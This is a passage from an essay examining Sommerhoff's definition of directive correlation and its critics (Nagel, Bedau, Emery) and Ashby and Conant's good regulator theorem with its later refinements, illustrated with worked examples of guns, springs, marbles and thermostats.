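Attachment theory fits Sommerhoff's definition well, but this does not show that Bowlby took the idea from him. *John Bowlby and ethology*, a Leiden dissertation based on the literature, archives and interviews, traces how Bowlby came to doubt the psychoanalytic explanation of the bond between mother and child. It attributes his new approach to ethology, the study of animals in natural settings, and above all to his close contact with the British ethologist Robert Hinde. Ethology gave him observations of how young animals stay with their parents, and control engineering already had the notion of behaviour that corrects itself towards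 a goal. Sommerhoff could have added a general analysis of what makes behaviour adapted, but attachment theory does not depend on his two clauses, because the same observations of children would support or refute it if *Analytical Biology* had never appeared.

### Organizations and their surroundings

Fred Emery and Merrelyn Emery explicitly acknowledge their debt to Sommerhoff in their work on organizations. That work grew out of a 1965 paper, *The Causal Texture of Organizational Environments*, by Fred Emery and the British social scientist Eric Trist. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (Emery, 1980), Fred Emery explained that anyone who treats an organization as an open system, one that exchanges things with its surroundings, also has to describe those surroundings. He and Trist distinguished four kinds. In the simplest, good and bad things are scattered at random. In the second, they cluster,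 so that one is a sign of another. The third contains rivals that react to each other. In the fourth, which they called "turbulent", the surroundings are themselves in motion. Emery remarked that the word "turbulent" had attracted attention, "if not much more".

The 1965 paper used L for a lawful connection, 1 for the system and 2 for the environment. L11 is a connection within the system, L12 is the system's action on the environment, L21 is the environment's action on the system, and L22 is a connection within the environment. According to *Fifty Years On* (2026), an account of what became of the paper, Fred Emery redefined L22 in 1977 as an extended social field of directive correlations. System and environment determine each other in this scheme.

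Sommerhoff's diagram has no arrow from R to E. But the Emerys treat the system's action on its surroundings (L12) as being as basic as the surroundings' action on the system (L21), and their surroundings consist largely of people and organizations with goals. For example, a small-town bakery has to fit its prices to those of a supermarket that is also adjusting its prices to the bakery's.

We can still describe such a case with Sommerhoff's clauses if we take one move at a time. Suppose both shops sell a loaf for £2.00, and each wants to be exactly 10p cheaper than the other. The bakery goes first and charges £1.90, the supermarket answers with £1.80, and they keep taking turns. At each move, C is the rival's last price, which persists as E until the shop has responded, and R is the new price. Every move succeeds when the shop makes it. After five moves each, the bakery charges £1.10 and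 the supermarket £1.00, which neither wanted. So directive correlation in both directions does not imply that the parties are adapted to each other in any sense that either would welcome. That kind of adaptation would also require their goals to be compatible, as those of the fig and the wasp mostly are.

The difference is deeper when the system's actions change which pairs match. Firing the town's gun does not change which bearing hits which course, but when a shop tests its prices, its customers learn to wait for the next cut. A price that would have sold every loaf in January may leave half of them unsold in March. The matched pairs and the range must then be dated, and an investigator may never see the same conditions twice. *Fifty Years On* claims that the formulation in terms of directive correlation allowed much greater precision and quantification. Greater precision is plausible,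 since the Emerys' analyst has to name a common starting condition and a goal. Quantification is more doubtful, because the definition supplies no scale of its own, and a stable list of matched pairs is hardest to obtain in the turbulent conditions that interested the Emerys most.

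## Why a ball settling in a bowl was not meant to count

A definition that covers bakeries as well as eye muscles may cover too much. Russell had noticed that lifeless things also reach the same end from many starting points. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl settles at the bottom, and if you flick it away it rolls back, but hardly anyone would say it had a goal.

The usual signs of goal-directedness do not exclude a ball settling in a bowl. Nagel relied on two, which he called plasticity and persistence. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines a system as plastic if it reaches an outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. A system is persistent if it makes compensating changes that keep it on course when disturbed within a certain range. Human temperature regulation has both properties, since it keeps the body at 37 degrees when the outside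 temperature suddenly rises or falls. But Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* points out that a marble in a bowl and a pendulum in gusty air are also plastic and persistent. Nagel accepted that if every such return to equilibrium counted, the term would apply to "well nigh all processes" and would no longer distinguish anything. (Some later definitions of optimization do include the ball.) Nagel and Sommerhoff both tried to exclude the marble by adding a condition on the variables.

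### The independence condition

Sommerhoff requires that no law of nature by itself fixes R once E is given. The town's gun meets this condition because the laws of physics allow any of the eight bearings while the aircraft is on any of the eight courses. That is why someone could run all 64 trials to find the matched pairs. If a law forced every gun to point at the nearest aircraft, 56 of those trials would be impossible, and the words "but no others" in clause (b) would have nothing to exclude. So besides ruling out cases like the ball in the bowl, the condition ensures that R and E could have failed to match.

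Nagel took the requirement of independence, which he called "orthogonality", from Sommerhoff, as Okasha (2022) documents in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. He also approved of Sommerhoff's aim of finding one account for people, organisms that have no intentions, and machines. Nagel published a first version of his own account in 1953, a fuller one in *The Structure of Science* (1961), and a revision in "Teleology Revisited" (1977), which began as lectures at Columbia University. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who had attended Nagel's seminar in 1947, wrote in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (2012) that the 1961 book endorsed the approach of Sommerhoff and Wiener but did not discuss independence. Bedau, however, cites particular pages of the 1961 book on the subject, so Nagel had probably adopted the requirement by then.

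Nagel's account starts with variables that together determine whether a system is in some state G. In his main example, G is blood that is about 90 per cent water. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. A disturbance, such as a dog drinking a bowl of water, is a change that would take the system out of G if nothing else changed. Nagel called the system "directively organized" if the kidneys and muscles then change their rates so that the blood returns to about 90 per cent water, and would do so for a range of disturbances. He did not need Sommerhoff's coenetic variable, although the drink could serve as one.

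Nagel added that, within certain limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The limits are needed because a dog whose blood had nearly dried up would have no working kidneys. Suppes, in his 1980 *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, described this condition as independence over the variables' normal range of values.

### A marble and a cold patient

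A marble in a shallow bowl is an example of what the condition excludes. Let C be the point where you release the marble, E its distance from the centre just afterwards, R the pull towards the centre, and G the marble's being at the centre at a fixed later time. A marble released 4 centimetres from the centre has twice as far to go as one released 2 centimetres out, but the pull on it is twice as strong, so both take the same time to reach the centre if friction is negligible.

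Clause (a) holds, because a different release point would change both the distance and the pull. Clause (b) seems to hold as well. If we could swap the two starting pulls, and each pull still stayed proportional to its marble's distance from the centre, the outer marble would take about 41 per cent longer to reach the centre and the inner one about 29 per cent less time, so neither would be there at the right moment.

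When the marble is 4 centimetres from the centre of the bowl, gravity and the slope fix R, the pull on it. An experimenter cannot give R any other value in that bowl at that distance, so the independence condition excludes the marble.

Temperature control, by contrast, meets the condition. In a cold wind a person, like Conant and Ashby's cow, normally loses more heat (E) and produces more (R), but physics does not require the two to rise together. A patient under a general anaesthetic loses heat in a cold operating theatre without shivering, and someone coming down with a fever shivers in a warm bed. The match between heat lost and heat produced depends on nerves that can fail.

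Nagel required the variables to be independent only at a single moment. Over an hour, heat production does affect heat loss, since a warmer body loses heat faster. Almost any two variables in a working body influence each other given enough time, so a condition that forbade all influence would exclude the systems Nagel wanted to include.

### A spring that satisfies both clauses

A weight on a spring, a lifeless system, also satisfies the restriction. The following calculation is not from Sommerhoff, Nagel or the critics discussed below, but it needs only elementary mechanics.

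Attach a weight to a horizontal spring on a frictionless track, pull it a distance A from its resting point, and let it go from rest at time 0. Write x for its position measured from the resting point, v for its velocity, and ω for 2π divided by the time of one full swing. Then

x = A cos(ωt)

v = −ωA sin(ωt).

After a quarter of a swing, ωt equals π/2 and the cosine is zero, so the weight is at its midpoint whatever its starting displacement A was. Let C be A, and let E and R be the weight's position x and velocity v at some moment t before the quarter swing ends. Let G be the condition that the weight is at its midpoint when the quarter swing ends.

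Clause (a) holds because neither the sine nor the cosine is zero between the release and the end of the quarter swing. A different A would therefore give a different x and a different v.

For clause (b) we have to know which pairs of position and velocity lead to G, including pairs that no release from rest would produce. A weight that has position x and velocity v at time t will, after a further s seconds, be at

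x cos(ωs) + (v/ω) sin(ωs).

The time left is s = π/(2ω) − t. Putting this in gives a final position of x sin(ωt) + (v/ω) cos(ωt), which is zero only if

v = −ωx·tan(ωt).

This is the matching rule. A weight released from rest obeys it for every A. If A is not zero, dividing the formula for v by the formula for x gives the rule, and if A is zero, both sides are zero. If we combine the position from a release at A₁ with the velocity from a release at A₂, the weight ends up (A₁ − A₂) sin(ωt) cos(ωt) away from the midpoint. This is zero only when A₁ and A₂ are the same, so clause (b) holds even in its strict form.

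Suppose a full swing takes 8 seconds and we look at the weight after 1 second. Its position at 2 seconds is then as follows.

| Case | Position at 1 second (cm) | Velocity at 1 second (cm per second) | Position at 2 seconds (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released at 10 cm | 7.07 | −5.55 | 0 |
| Released at 20 cm | 14.14 | −11.11 | 0 |
| Position from 10 cm, velocity from 20 cm | 7.07 | −11.11 | −5 |
| Position from 20 cm, velocity from 10 cm | 14.14 | −5.55 | 5 |

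The spring also meets the independence condition. No law of nature fixes the weight's velocity when it is 7.07 centimetres from its resting point, and a tap with a finger at that moment could give it any velocity. The velocity is −5.55 in the first case only because someone released the weight from rest at 10 centimetres.

The example still works if the track is not perfectly smooth. With a light drag proportional to speed, every release still brings the weight to the midpoint at the same moment, though slightly later than without drag. The weight passes straight through the midpoint instead of staying there, but this does not disqualify the example, because a shell's meeting with an aircraft is just as brief.

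A marble that starts from rest in a shallow, frictionless bowl follows the same equations. It therefore fails the independence condition when R is the pull on it but passes when R is its velocity, so the condition excludes the marble only under the first description.

### Separate parts, and who separates them

The natural reply is that R and E must belong to separate parts. A gun and an aircraft are separate objects, whereas position and velocity are both properties of one weight. Nagel seems to have reasoned similarly. According to Lee and McShea, he denied that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed because it has no internal mechanism whose parts respond to each other. In a homing torpedo, by contrast, a change in the angle of the sound from the ship acts through several connected parts to turn the rudder.

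But the weight and the spring are two parts, and x is also the length by which the spring is stretched, so we can assign E to the spring and R to the weight without changing any number in the table. A defender of the definition could answer that the weight's velocity is just the rate at which the spring's length changes, so we have described one motion twice. That seems right to me, but then the definition has to require more than two parts being involved.

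Two logs floating in a harbour would meet a stricter requirement. Let C be the level of the tide, E the height of one log, R the height of the other, and G the goal that a round pebble stays on a plank laid across them. A higher tide would raise both logs and leave the plank level. If one log were at its high-tide height and the other at its low-tide height, the pebble would roll off. No law ties the two heights together, since either log could run aground or soak up water and sink. The logs are as separate as a gun and an aircraft, yet they meet every condition in the definition. A defender of the definition must either accept that the logs' heights are directively correlated, for a goal that interests nobody, or find another condition.

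The definition also does not specify where to divide a system from its environment. Conant and Ashby counted a hunter's gun among the things his brain had to deal with, but the verdict would have been the same if they had counted it as part of the hunter. With the spring, the verdict depends on the division. Biology has awkward cases too. McShea has proposed that goal-directed systems consist of something that moves within a larger "field" which directs it, as a bacterium moves within a gradient of food, or a person in the dark feels along a wall for the light switch. Much of what keeps the bacterium on course then lies outside it. A marble in a bowl has the same structure, though McShea offered this as a structure common to goal-directed systems, not as a test for excluding everything else.

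Nagel had doubts about how objective the classification was. In a passage from *The Structure of Science* that Suppes quotes, Nagel noted that physicists before Newton had regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. He left open whether we might often classify the same system differently, depending on our perspective and assumptions. Okasha goes further and suggests that the processes we call goal-directed may have nothing in common except that they remind us of a conscious agent pursuing an aim.

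I doubt that the boundary problem makes goal-directedness a matter of opinion. Speed also depends on a choice, since a passenger may be at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the platform, but once we have chosen a frame, the passenger's speed is a matter of fact. Likewise, once someone has said what C, R, E and G are, whether the clauses hold does not depend on how anyone feels about the system. Bedau makes a related objection to the view that human interest decides what is goal-directed. There are surely species nobody will ever discover whose behaviour has goals, and caring about a marble does not give it a goal. Still, physicists can state every speed relative to a frame and lose nothing, whereas a biologist who wants to exclude the spring needs a reason to prefer one division to another, and the definition does not give one.

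### The governor and the broken bowl

Bedau mainly objects that Nagel's version doesn't specify which variables have to be independent. If any two will do, a slightly modified pendulum satisfies the condition. The bob could hang from a rubber band whose length varies with air temperature, or the whole pendulum could hang from a balloon, so that gravity weakens slightly as the balloon rises. Gravity and temperature are independent, but neither pendulum is any more goal-directed than an ordinary one. Most real pendulums have some such complication, so on this reading the condition excludes only idealized ones.

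These examples are less damaging to Sommerhoff than to Nagel. A push on the bob does not change the temperature, so it does not change the band's resting length. If C is the push and R is that length, clause (a) fails.

Bedau then supposes that the forces that restore the system must be independent of one another. A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it meets this requirement, because gravity and magnetism both draw the bob back. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude the pendulum, but Bedau argues that it would also exclude Nagel's main example, in which the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the water in the blood and not to each other. Sommerhoff's account of coordination needs only a common cause, so it would readmit the kidneys and muscles. But it would also readmit the pendulum, because the magnetic and gravitational forces both respond to the position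 of the bob.

The debate most relevant to Sommerhoff is about how disturbance and response are related. If Nagel meant that the forces that deflect a system must be independent of the forces that restore it, his condition excludes nearly everything he wanted to include. In a healthy animal the two are not independent, since the response balances the disturbance. This objection, which the philosopher Andrew Woodfield raised in 1976, works against that wording but not against Sommerhoff's, which allows R and E to vary together as closely as you like so long as a law of nature alone is not enough to make them do so.

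Nagel's reply in 1977 brought him back to roughly this position. He asked only that the variables be independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor of a steam engine, in which two heavy balls on hinged arms spin with the engine. When the engine runs too fast, the arms spread and reduce the supply of steam. Nagel pointed out that if the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The match between them comes from the linkage, and no known law of nature would produce it otherwise.

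Bedau answers that we can disconnect a bowl too. If we smash it or slice off its sides, a displaced marble is no longer pulled towards the centre. The balance between displacement and pull therefore also came from how the system was put together, so the marble meets Nagel's revised condition.

We could vary the pull on the marble by replacing the bowl with a steeper one instead of smashing it. This answers the possible objection that a disconnected governor leaves two variables, speed and spread, that can take any values together, while a smashed bowl leaves only a marble on a table and no pull to vary. In the steeper bowl, the pull on the marble at 4 centimetres from the centre would be stronger, and with enough bowls we could produce a wide range of pulls at that distance. I think Bedau is right about this. Gravity fixes the pull only for a given bowl, just as mechanics fixes the spread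 of the arms only for a given linkage. The condition separates the governor from the bowl only if we have already decided to treat the bowl's shape as fixed and the linkage as something that might have been different.

Nagel knew that his reply relied on a distinction between laws of nature and regularities that hold only in particular structures, and he defended it. He also spoke of *known* laws, so a discovery in physics could remove a system from the goal-directed class without any change in the system. According to Suppes, Nagel accepted this as an honest admission about the state of science. The result is still odd, because organisms were behaving in goal-directed ways long before there were physicists.

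The philosopher Robert Van Gulick instead required that the causal connection between disturbance and response not be simple and direct. Bedau replies with an absurd machine in which a steel bob hangs on a rubber band beneath a balloon, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and the temperature around it depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. But the traffic changes the length of the band whether or not anyone has pushed the bob, so much of the machinery does not connect the disturbance to the response. A better machine could surely route that connection through any number of pulleys, though, and it is hard to see why adding pulleys should give a pendulum a goal.

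Bedau concludes that the marble's behaviour lacks value, because its return to the bottom of the bowl does no good to anyone or anything. He imagines an animal that keeps its balance using an organ with a marble-like body in a bowl. This marble rolls in the same way, but it is part of a goal-directed system because its rolling benefits the animal. Sommerhoff could describe this case without mentioning benefit. The animal's legs respond to a tilt that the marble registers, and a different tilt would have produced a different correction, so the two clauses apply to the legs. Bedau's proposal excludes the logs in the harbour, since nobody gains from a level plank. It is less convincing about a homing torpedo that still turns towards ships after the navy that launched it has ceased to exist. Bedau allows that it may be enough for someone to have intended or expected a benefit. That would cover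 the torpedo, but only by appealing to the kind of mental state that Sommerhoff wanted to leave out.

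## Ashby's restatement in set theory and the good regulator theorem

In Ashby's version of directive correlation, G is whatever set of outcomes an investigator wants to ask about, and Ashby did not try to say what makes an outcome good. He tried to state exactly when a response keeps events inside G, and he worked on this for years after his 1952 review. *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*, a page on ashby.info from his index to his journal, lists nine entries between 1958 and 1963.

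Ashby restated directive correlation in set theory in both of his 1958 entries. In 1959 he found another way of writing it, and wondered whether isomorphisms (exact correspondences between the structures of two systems) are more common around an equilibrium. By 1961 he was working out how to get from simple equilibrium to directive correlation, a step that anticipates later accounts of goals as basins of attraction. He summarized another 1961 entry as "It is often forgotten that planning must have a goal", and indexed it under directive correlation's need for a goal. In the last entry, from 1963, he connected directive correlation with the correction of noise.

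*Volume 22 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, which he began in 1958, also contains his 1960 conclusion that no regulator can do better than one whose present state and input completely determine what it does next. A regulator therefore gains nothing by leaving its responses to chance. Ashby did not index this conclusion under Sommerhoff's name, but the theorem he and Roger Conant published in 1970 depends on it.

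Conant and Ashby took their set-theoretic formula from "The Set Theory of Mechanism and Homeostasis", a paper they dated to 1967. According to Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999), the paper first appeared in 1962 as a report of the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, and appeared again in a yearbook in 1964.

### Three mappings and a goal

Conant and Ashby considered several ways of defining regulation and called Sommerhoff's perhaps the most general. Their version uses three mappings. A *mapping* from one set to another assigns to each member of the first exactly one member of the second. With D for the disturbances (Sommerhoff's coenetic variable), S for the environmental variable, R for the responses and Z for all possible outcomes, the mappings are

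φ: D → S

ρ: D → R

ψ: R × S → Z.

R × S is the set of all pairs that consist of one response and one environmental condition. For the town's gun, φ takes the pilot's course to the aircraft's position, ρ takes the same course to the crew's bearing, and ψ takes a bearing and a position to a hit or a miss. R is a good regulator if

ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) belongs to G for every d in D.

The hunter and the pheasant fit the same scheme. Suppose the bird crosses from the left with the wind behind it while the hunter stands awkwardly on a slope. Together, these conditions are one value of d. φ maps d to how the bird will fly and how the gun will swing, and ρ maps it to what happens in the hunter's brain. ψ maps these two results to an event, and G is the set of events in which the shot hits the bird. The hunter is a good regulator only if he hits the bird for every d in D. No real hunter can hit under all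 conditions, so a fair description of one has to leave some angles and winds out of D, just as Sommerhoff's definition needs a range.

Conant and Ashby also gave the condition in a form without d. To derive it, start with ψ⁻¹(G), the set of all pairs (r, s) that ψ sends into G. This set works as a lookup table, since for any s it lists the responses that would succeed. Now apply φ first. A disturbance d leads to the condition φ(d), and the table then lists every r that would succeed against it. The combination, [ψ⁻¹(G)]φ, is therefore the set of all pairs (d, r) in which r would succeed against d. But ρ is also a set of pairs, one pair (d, ρ(d)) for each disturbance, and regulation succeeds when all of them are in the larger set:

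ρ ⊂ [ψ⁻¹(G)]φ.

The sign ⊂ means "is contained in". Since the empty set is contained in every set, a gun that never responded would satisfy the formula. Conant and Ashby therefore added that ρ must be a mapping that assigns one response to each disturbance.

The scheme does not require the quantities to be continuous or the relations between them to be linear. The variables may also depend partly on earlier times, so the scheme covers regulators with memory.

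### Clauses that the formula drops

The formula omits the words "but no others" from Sommerhoff's clause (b). It requires only that the pairs that actually occur lead to G, even if other pairs would too, so it also covers a shell with a moderate burst.

We can count the policies that the change allows. In the example of the gun with eight bearings and eight courses, we assume that the courses lie side by side, with 1 and 8 at opposite edges. The crew's policy is a table that gives a bearing for each course, so there are 8⁸ possible policies.

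| Shell | Pairs of course and bearing that hit | Tables that satisfy the formula | Tables that satisfy both of Sommerhoff's clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits only the matching course | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Also reaches neighbouring courses | 22 | 2,916 | 0 |
| Covers the whole sky | 64 | 16,777,216 | 0 |

With the moderate burst, courses 1 and 8 each have two bearings that work and the other six courses have three, which gives 2 × 3⁶ × 2 tables. None of them satisfies Sommerhoff's clauses for all eight courses, since every bearing hits at least two courses. It seems unreasonable to deny that a crew who hit every aircraft are aiming at them just because their shells burst widely, so the formula improves on Sommerhoff's definition here.

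In the last row, however, every table passes, including the one that gives bearing 3 for every course. A gun rusted in place therefore counts as a good regulator if its shell is large enough. The formula also no longer includes clause (a), so a jammed boiler counts as a good regulator where the weather never changes.

An investigator can partly make up for this by choosing D well. If D includes a night on which the jammed boiler would fail, the formula excludes the boiler. No choice of courses helps with the sky-wide shell, and we have to look at ψ to see that the aiming contributes nothing. Conant and Ashby could accept this because they wanted to know whether outcomes stay good, whereas Sommerhoff wanted to know whether outcomes are good because the response fits the circumstances.

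### Control by cause and control by error

In the formula, ρ maps D directly to R, but the information may take a longer route. Conant and Ashby drew a second diagram in which the disturbance affects S and the regulator gets information about it only through S. They called regulation by feedforward *cause-controlled* and regulation by feedback *error-controlled*. Their cow uses both, the first through its skin and the second through the centre in its brain.

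They held that error control can never be perfect. Suppose a thermostat kept a room at exactly 20 degrees through every change in the weather. Its only input, the room's temperature, would never change, so it would run the boiler at a constant rate. But a constant supply of heat cannot offset a varying loss, so the room would not stay at 20.

Take the heated house from the first section, with the room at 20 degrees, the air outside at 5 and the boiler adding 1.5 degrees an hour. The outside temperature suddenly drops to 5 below zero. An outdoor sensor raises the output to 2.5 immediately, and the room stays at 20. A thermostat still reads 20 and leaves the output at 1.5, so after an hour the room is at

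20 + (−5 − 20)/10 + 1.5 = 19 degrees.

A sophisticated enough thermostat could calculate the outside temperature from that one-degree drop. It would add 3.4 degrees in the next hour, which brings the room back to exactly 20, and 2.5 degrees an hour from then on. However sophisticated it was, it could not have prevented the drop in the first hour.

Whether the claim holds depends on what counts as the outcome. If Z includes the temperature during the first hour, some variation always remains. If Z is the temperature from the second hour onwards, and the weather holds steady after the change, error control can be perfect. Conant and Ashby based their general claim on an earlier paper by Conant, which measured the information that passes from D to Z, and they described error control as primitive and demonstrably inferior. In making that judgement, they took for granted that the regulator can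 sense the cause. A thermostat detects the effect of an open window within the hour, but the outdoor sensor does not. Similarly, a cow that relied on its skin alone would not detect the cooling caused by drinking a lot of icy water.

### How many responses a regulator needs

Even perfect information is of little use to a crew with too few bearings to choose from. Ashby had already stated the general rule, the *law of requisite variety*, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety here means the number of distinct values something can take.

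Suppose the gun can be locked at only four bearings, 1, 3, 5 and 7, while aircraft still come on any of eight courses. The outcome is how far the shot is off, measured in courses, so bearing 3 is off by 0 against course 3 and by 1 against course 4. For any one bearing, different courses give different outcomes. The crew know the course and pick the best bearing they have. With eight courses and only four bearings, they must use at least one bearing for two or more courses, and those courses give different outcomes. So at least two distinct outcomes remain, however well the crew choose.

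They can get it down to exactly two by using bearing 1 for courses 1 and 2, bearing 3 for courses 3 and 4, and so on. The shot is then off by 0 or by 1. In general, if each response gives different outcomes against different disturbances, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the division into a subtraction, with variety in bits. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online explanation of the rule, includes a further term K for buffering, meaning any passive reduction of the disturbance. Writing V for variety and Z for the outcomes, we get

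V(Z) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

For the gun without buffering, this is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, or two outcomes. If the shell's burst also reaches the next higher course, errors of 0 and 1 both count as hits. This adds one bit of buffering, so the result is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 bits, or one outcome. A thick coat is a similar buffer, since it reduces how much a person has to shiver.

Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, related the law to a theorem by Claude Shannon. Shannon considered a noisy telephone line with a second line that carries corrections. The second line can remove nearly all the errors only if its capacity at least equals the uncertainty that the noise creates. In the gun's case, the pilot's choice corresponds to the noise and introduces three bits of uncertainty. The crew's bearings can correct two, so one bit remains in the outcome. Ashby listed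 *Analytical Biology* among the paper's six references, next to the book by Shannon and Weaver that contains the theorem.

The law sets no limit if different courses can give the same outcome with the same bearing. For example, if the crew record only hits and misses, they can't hit every time with four bearings, but they can reduce the variety of outcomes to one by missing every time.

### Low entropy instead of a goal

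That absurd policy counts as successful under the criterion on which Conant and Ashby based their best-known result. After giving the formula with G, they mentioned two other measures of success. One is to keep the outcomes' root-mean-square, a kind of average size of the error, sufficiently small. The other is to keep their *entropy* small. If outcome z has probability p(z), the entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

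where Σ means that we add up the terms for all outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Conant and Ashby adopted it because it applies even to outcomes that one can only classify, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net. For the rest of the paper, successful regulation meant that H(Z) is as small as possible.

This is a large change, because entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on which outcomes anyone wants. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit (about 177 degrees Celsius), which makes it excellent by this measure. The crews from the earlier comparison of guns also rank in a strange order if all eight courses are equally common and Z records only hits and misses.

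| Crew | Hits in 8 | Entropy of the outcome, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Right bearing every time | 8 | 0 |
| Every pair of neighbouring entries exchanged | 0 | 0 |
| Bearing chosen by rolling a die | 1 on average | 0.54 |
| Two entries exchanged | 6 | 0.81 |

The crew that never hits ties for first place, and the crew that hits six aircraft in eight comes last. If mountains shielded courses 4 to 8 so that the gun could hit only on courses 1 to 3, the crew would do best by missing on those as well.

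Conant and Ashby remarked that entropy and root-mean-square tend to agree, since both are zero when the outcome is constant. But the root-mean-square is zero only if we measure errors from that constant value. The error in Scholten's room is about 157 degrees when measured from the 20 degrees that people want. Ashby's 1961 remark about plans that lack a goal applies rather well to his 1970 paper with Conant.

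### The good regulator theorem

The theorem concerns a regulator that responds to each condition s with certain probabilities. For example, it may use r₁ two-thirds of the time and r₂ otherwise. The frequencies of the conditions in S are fixed, and ψ determines the outcome of each pair of condition and response. Conant and Ashby showed that the simplest of the regulators that make H(Z) as small as possible always responds to the same condition in the same way, so its responses are given by a mapping h from S to R, with r = h(s).

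The proof relies on the fact that entropy falls when some probability moves from a less likely outcome to a more likely one. Two outcomes at 50 per cent each have an entropy of 1 bit, but at 60 and 40 per cent they have 0.97 bits.

Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to s with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and that these lead to different outcomes, z₁ and z₂. One outcome, say z₁, is at least as likely overall as the other. Using r₁ slightly more often and r₂ slightly less when s occurs would then move probability from z₂ to z₁ and lower the entropy, which is impossible if the regulator was already optimal. So all the responses that an optimal regulator uses for a given s must lead to the same outcome.

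It follows that we can keep one of those responses for each s and discard the others without changing any outcome. The result is a mapping from S to R, which completes the proof. (Conant and Ashby assumed, to save trouble, that all optimal regulators produce the same probabilities of outcomes.)

Harwood gives an example with three equally likely conditions. In two of them, the regulator's response leads to outcome z₁. In the third, the regulator tosses a coin to choose between a response that leads to z₁ and one that leads to z₃. The outcome is therefore z₁ with probability 5/6 and z₃ with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chose the first response, the entropy would be zero. If both responses led to z₁, the coin toss would not increase the entropy, and Conant and Ashby would call the regulator only "unnecessarily complex".

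The conclusion also follows without entropy, from the older criterion that a regulator succeeds if it keeps every outcome in G. Such a regulator might respond differently to two disturbances that produce the same condition s. For each s, we can choose one of the responses it uses there and have it give that response every time s occurs. The chosen response already succeeds with s, so every outcome remains in G, and R is now a mapping of S. Under this criterion, the crew that always misses does not count as successful.

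Conant and Ashby drew a much more ambitious conclusion from r = h(s). They held that the regulator is a *model* of the system, that engineers must therefore build models, and that there can no longer be a question whether the brain models its environment. They admitted that some optimal regulators are not models, but only because those regulators are unnecessarily complicated.

### Whether the regulator is a model

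Most of the later criticism concerns the word "model". *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022) finds the main theorem correct but trivial. Harwood points out that a mapping may send every s to the same r, so that the regulator's behaviour reveals nothing about the system. The rusted gun with the sky-wide shell satisfies the theorem in this way, though nobody would call it a model of the aircraft.

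John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) points out a second problem. Conant and Ashby describe a regulator that gets its information from the disturbance, but they prove their theorem for one that can observe all of S when it chooses its response. For the theorem to apply, the hunter's brain would have to know exactly how the bird and the gun were going to move. A regulator that copied S would then count as a model of it, however complex S was, even though it had nothing to work out.

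Wentworth repaired the theorem in stages, first giving the regulator an input from which it could work out S exactly, instead of S itself. The original proof still works, but it shows only that the best simple regulator behaves *as if* it first worked out S and then responded. It might have reached the same responses another way. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* uses this version and lets chance affect the outcome even when R and S are fixed.

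Next, Wentworth replaced low entropy with high expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. This restores a goal, because someone has to decide how much each outcome is worth. It also handles incomplete information. If two blurred radar pictures leave the same odds on each of the eight courses, the best bearing is the same for both, so a regulator without needless variation responds only to the odds. Wentworth was not sure that the result would hold for entropy, because the best response to one picture can then depend on the responses to all the others. For example, to keep entropy low, the gun that can reach only three courses should miss on those three, but only because it has to miss on the rest.

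His last version does require the regulator to contain something that deserves to be called a model. For example, a lookout might see an aircraft at dusk and leave a note for a gunner, who can't see the aircraft but later receives orders specifying the value of a hit on each course. The note must be as short as possible while still allowing the best shot under any orders that might arrive.

Suppose one sighting would leave odds of 60 to 40 between courses 2 and 3, and another would leave odds of 90 to 10. If all hits are worth the same, the gunner should aim at course 2 in both cases, and the note need only contain "2". But if the orders make a hit on course 3 worth five times as much, the gunner should aim at course 3 after the first sighting, where 0.4 × 5 is more than 0.6, and at course 2 after the second, where 0.1 × 5 is less than 0.9. So the note has to distinguish the two sightings.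 It should not distinguish sightings that leave the same odds, since that would waste words. If the possible orders are varied enough that any two different odds call for different aims under at least one order, the shortest adequate note encodes the odds and nothing else.

The argument is sound, but it applies only when information arrives in stages, storing it uses significant resources, and later events can change which response is best. A thermostat with a single setting does not meet these conditions. An animal that may later need to find food, a mate or a hiding place comes closer, though evolution need not have made its memory as compact as possible.

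### Models in the eye of an observer

Researchers in artificial life have built many simulated creatures that do their tasks without an apparent model of their surroundings. To account for these as well, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, redefined what it means to have a model. They describe an agent and its environment as two coupled machines that run in discrete steps. At each step the agent acts, the environment changes and sends back a signal, and the agent's state changes in response. An observer picks a *good set* of joint states of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a *regulating set*, a non-empty set of joint states that the pair cannot leave once it is in it.

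Given a regulating set, the observer can attribute beliefs to the agent. When the agent is in state x, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that occur together with x in the regulating set. If this belief is true, the pair of states is in the regulating set and stays there after the next step, so the agent's updated belief is also true. The beliefs always imply success, because the regulating set lies inside the good set. Virgo and colleagues also prove the converse, so being a good regulator is equivalent to having suitable beliefs of this kind.

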